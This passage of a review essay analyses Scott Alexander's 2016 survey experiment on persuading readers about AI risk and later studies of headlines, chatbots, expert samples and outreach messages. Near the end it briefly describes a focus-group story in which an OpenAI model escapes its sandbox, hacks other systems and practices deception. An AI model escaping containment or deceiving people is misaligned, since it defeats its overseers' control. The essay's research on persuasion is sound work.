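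It is also unclear how many of the 2,347 people in the follow-up had taken the first survey. In *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander (2016) posted an open link and asked people who had missed the first survey not to take this one. A commenter, Shieldfoss, who had worked in opinion research, warned that some would take it anyway. It would have been better to let everyone in and ask early on whether they had taken the first survey, with "I don't remember" as an option. Newcomers who gave a birth digit would have been placed in one of the five groups without having read its essay, which would have made the groups look more alike than they were.

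The form also initially had no option for people whose birth dates ended in 8. Alexander fixed this after the first comment. Anyone who had already chosen 9 instead was still in the correct group, the control group, but anyone who had chosen 7 was in the group assigned Cohen's essay.

Researchers usually check whether some groups lost more participants than others. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, did a simple version of this check in a survey experiment that asked 2,000 people whether AI, robots or both needed careful management. The share giving no usable answer was 11.4 percent in the AI group, 9.6 percent in the robots group and 13.3 percent in the group asked about both, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Alexander's post has no table comparing losses across his five groups.

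Two-thirds is also high compared with later work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment with chatbots that argued about politics, found that between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. The subjects and methods are too different to prove Alexander wrong, but it is safer to conclude that some of the effect lasted than that two-thirds of it did.

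### Who answered, and what a 6 means

Alexander described his participants as "heavily selected for liking my writing". Several readers thought this selection was unfair to Cantor, whose academic style was among the least like Alexander's. Cantor said his essay had done well elsewhere, reaching the front page of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. He had wanted to keep readers from wondering whether he was crazy, and a reader called williamgr thought he had succeeded. A group of civil servants might have ranked the four essays quite differently.

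The sample could have biased the size of the effect in either direction. Most participants already knew the subject, and Autolykos argued that an argument you have heard before shouldn't move you, even if it is correct. That would make the effect smaller than it would be among newcomers. But people who enjoy reading long essays on odd subjects may be unusually easy to persuade with one. The larger rise among newcomers supports the first point, but they were also Slate Star Codex readers. The half-point effect is a fair estimate for Alexander's readers but a poor guide to the effect on other people.

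Gazeboist didn't know what being "3" concerned about AI risk meant, for example whether it meant three times as concerned as the person who cares least. Gazeboist also admitted to liking the numbers 3, 7 and, to a lesser extent, 8. Such differences in how people use the scale mostly don't matter when comparing large groups, because each group should contain about as many people who like the number 7. But they make it hard to say how much concern half a point represents.

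switchnode suggested asking some participants for actual probabilities on the likelihood questions, because equal steps on a ten-point scale can hide very unequal changes of mind. Someone whose estimate of the chance of hostile AI rises from 0.1 to 1 percent now thinks it ten times as likely, but might still tick 1 both times. Someone who goes from 50 to 60 percent has changed their mind less dramatically, but might go up a whole point. switchnode acknowledged that people may fit the scale to their own starting beliefs, in which case the first person would go from 1 to 2 and the problem would mostly disappear.

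The main question was also vague about which risks it covered. One programmer, 6jfvkd8lu7cc, couldn't answer it honestly because they worried much less about a sudden superintelligence than about people trusting software beyond its limits, such as an automated dam that fails to recognize a rare emergency. A high rating would have suggested that they feared superintelligence, but a low one would have hidden their main worry. Alexander's essays could have changed what such people worried about without changing their ratings.

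The experiment also didn't require readers to act on their opinions. Michael_S, who had suggested offering readers a chance to donate, also mentioned the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give away part of one's income. Actions like these would be more convincing than ratings, but they are rare, so measuring a change in them requires a large sample. If 2 percent of the control group and 3 percent of the AI-risk readers donated, the essays would have raised the share of readers who donated by half. With Alexander's sample sizes, the margin of error on that one-point difference would be about 1.2 percentage points, so he would probably have missed it.

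### The data and the missing year

Alexander published his data, which he called "chaotic and confusingly-labeled". Two of the four links didn't work until williamgr posted the correct addresses. A few commenters used the files to check individual points, and PedroS's table is the closest to a reanalysis. Nobody seems to have published a fuller one.

The one-year follow-up doesn't seem to have appeared either. Alexander was counting on people to forget which essay they had read, but two participants told him they expected to remember. Attrition would have been a bigger problem. If 1,500 people had answered, with 300 in each group, the margin of error for comparing the four AI-risk essays with the control would have been 0.32 points. The effect was probably no more than about 0.4 points after a month, so unless it had hardly faded over the next eleven months, the follow-up would not have shown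 whether any of it remained.

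## Later experiments on persuading people about AI risk

Five months after publishing his results, Alexander wrote about persuasion again in the Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He was answering writers who had concluded from Brexit and Donald Trump's election that facts don't persuade people. Alexander thought hardly anyone had tried real debate, in which two people agree to meet, listen and risk being convinced. He didn't expect an hour of it to convert anyone, and said his own changes of mind had come from "a series of different things, each taking me a fraction of the way". The essay never mentions the experiment or AI risk, though the half-point rise would have been a good example of such a partial change.

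Alexander defended argument, though it is slow, because it favors whoever is right. Tobacco companies can make documentaries as moving as the ones doctors make, so over time neither side gains from them. Good arguments are easier to find for true claims than for false ones, which is why he called debate an "asymmetric weapon". This sets a harder test for a persuasive essay than his experiment did, because readers should change their minds only if the argument is good. Most later researchers have measured only whether readers changed their minds.

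### Headlines, short arguments and longer reading

The largest later experiments used news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of them in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about either AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

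The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third, Hoes and Gilardi also used a 1-to-10 scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that increase was no longer significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

A 1-to-5 scale has four steps and a 1-to-10 scale has nine, so a rise of 0.25 on the first should correspond to a rise of 0.56 on the second, close to Alexander's figure. The actual rise on the 1-to-10 scale was little more than half that. People evidently don't treat a longer scale as a stretched version of a shorter one, so converting results from one study's scale to another's can easily produce a figure that is wrong by a factor of two.

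Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. If anything, the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms too, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though only the first increase remained significant after the correction. Alexander had suspected that worried readers simply raise all their answers. He seems to have been partly right, since the rise also appeared, at roughly half the size, for harms the headlines hadn't mentioned.

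AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reported a more informal poll from 2024. The poll asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. It introduced all eleven as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but one argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. That argument was the kind of control that one of Alexander's readers had joked about with his space hamsters.

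In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 100 people going up and 75 going down about 6 percent of the time. The irrelevant argument, about music, did third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking is mostly noise. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the public can tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one.

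In an earlier round, the researchers had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The direction reversed when the researchers removed the counterarguments. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply. Cantor's essay and Alexander's FAQ both do this, which may be one reason so few of their readers became less concerned.

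An appeal to expert opinion performed worst, although campaigners use it constantly. The argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 percent. Participants had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11, so the same commenter plausibly suggested that the experts' figure may have reassured them.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer readings in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They paid Americans to read excerpts from three articles, with a comprehension test after each, and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of the nine questions correctly. One group of 97 read about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing and a more negative view of AI's effect on society. For the latter, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion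 had shifted than if it hadn't. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to Alexander's essays.

Some of these results are less certain than they look. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have been harder to agree with. The question about society was the same both times, but they compared this group only with its own earlier answers, the practice Bland and Altman warned against, even though they had 718 other participants for comparison.

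Those 718 had read neutral explanations of AI systems. Half the versions used humanlike language, such as "how they think", and half avoided it, which made little or no difference to people's opinions. Alexander similarly did not find a difference between four essays that made the same case in different styles, though humanlike wording is only a small part of style.

### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for another 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).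 They could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people there. Those 89 people's average estimate of the probability of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

The rise depended heavily on how much people had already heard:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
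| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Alexander's newcomers also moved further than his other readers, perhaps because they started out less concerned. At Harvard, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's first estimates, which makes that explanation less likely. The others had probably already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The drop among experts comes from two people, so it means very little.

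The study had no control group, and the audience filled in the second survey right after listening to one of its authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report more concern. They also emphasize the median estimate, which rose from 50 to 70 percent. Because people chose from seven ranges, the median couldn't rise by less than 20 points, so the average is a better guide. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, and before it began, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

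The experiment most like Alexander's tested people who work on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 of them, and 111 took part. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, was the control. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but not significantly, and Field found no significant difference between the texts.

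Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews and resist changing them. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If Alexander's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5, an effect of 0.6 points from his essays would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. If Field's participants had responded as strongly, and their answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, a comparison of the three warnings with the *WIRED* article would have been significant only about one time in three.

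Sixty-three percent of these experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, so most had not already weighed the case and rejected it. Alexander's FAQ relies on this argument, which comes from Omohundro. The choice of texts may also have mattered. Field cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI researchers, which suggested that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers and have less taste for philosophy. Neither Alexander's four essays nor Joy's fit that preference well.

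### Chatbots and lasting effects

None of these researchers reports following up with participants a month later, as Alexander did. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain rated political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them. Some people read a 200-word message by an AI instead, and a control group had no such conversation. The messages moved people by 6 to 7 points, and the conversations moved them by about 3 to 3.6 points more. The researchers calculated that the conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive. About two-fifths of the conversations' effect remained after a month, compared with two-thirds in Alexander's experiment.

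The long essays in Alexander's experiment raised scores by 0.6 points, or 6.7 percent of the distance from 1 to 10. That is about the same as the effect of a 200-word message.

But converting scales is unreliable, as the headline experiments showed, and the people and questions also differed. The British participants were paid to discuss one of 707 political issues, and many had probably given theirs little thought, whereas most of Alexander's readers already knew the debate about AI. The British participants also rated how much they agreed with an opinion, while Alexander's readers rated how worried they were. A person can be persuaded in nine minutes that a tax should rise, but may need longer to start worrying about extinction.

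The figures for how much of the effect remained after a month also measure different things. The British figure is a share of the gap between the people who talked to a chatbot and the control group. Alexander's is a share of his readers' rise since the pretest, with no comparison to the Cantor group. A fair comparison of the formats would give similar people either an essay or a chatbot on AI risk, ask both groups the same question, and ask it again a month later.

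Newer chatbots seem to be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. An advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and a chatbot by 20.3. However, the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns. People who talked to it got more argument as well as a conversation, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The British comparison with a 200-word message has the same weakness.

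Conversations can also persuade people only if they want to have them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped run the British experiments, and its *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that it is unknown how much people will engage in such long discussions outside a survey. People were already reading Urban's essay by choice before Alexander used it.

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which campaigns on AI risk, has a chatbot that argues that AI poses a risk. Afterwards it asks users how helpful the chat was, from 0 for "Not at all" to 10 for "Completely changed my mind". The average is 4.46, and the group concludes that users moved nearly halfway to a complete change of mind. That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody asked users for their views beforehand, and a user who already agreed and enjoyed the chat might well choose a 5.

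*Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which 79 percent of people said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. This result has a similar problem, because people were judging how much their own concern had changed right after reading material meant to increase it.

### Worry and action

Extinction may be a poor subject for campaigners who want people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which themes might mobilize them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. If so, the average person would struggle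 with Urban's leaps in intelligence and Alexander's AI that makes breakthroughs ever faster, however much readers of Slate Star Codex enjoyed them.

This doesn't contradict the experiments in which concern rose. Hoes and Gilardi's participants took catastrophe more seriously after reading about it but still thought present harms were more likely. A message can change what people believe about extinction without getting them to write to a politician, and Alexander measured only changes in belief. Trippenbach and colleagues work mostly for campaign groups and were looking for a strategy, so people with less at stake need to test their advice.

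For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. The story that worked with all the groups started with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and left future catastrophes until the end. Focus groups can't show how much such a story would persuade the public, but they are a reasonable way to choose one for a proper experiment.

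### AI and the public since 2016

The middle of that story concerned an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and practiced deception. In 2016 this would still have been fiction, so Alexander and his fellow authors had to use imaginary machines that cured cancer or made paperclips.

Their essays all predate current AI systems. A republished version of the *Superintelligence FAQ* now opens with a note from the editor, who calls it several years out of date but still a solid introduction. Below Alexander's remark about first-grade reading tests, the editor adds that GPT-4 outscores 89 percent of people on the SAT and on exams for law students and lawyers. The editor's comparison is now dated too. Chen and colleagues cite a test of graduate-level science on which the best models' scores rose from 54 percent in June 2024 to 93 percent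 in December 2025.

In 2016, participants doubted few claims more than the claim that human-level AI would arrive before 2100. Readers now would accept it more easily, but fewer of them would find the essays' arguments new. Nobody seems to have tested the same four essays on a new group of readers, so it is hard to say which change would matter more.

The public has heard more about the subject. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on a San Francisco Bay Area gathering about how to spread the message, which included a panel of experts in talking to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. When Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 8,559 Americans that January, AI had gained more in importance over the past year than any other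 issue, but it still ranked 29th out of 39.
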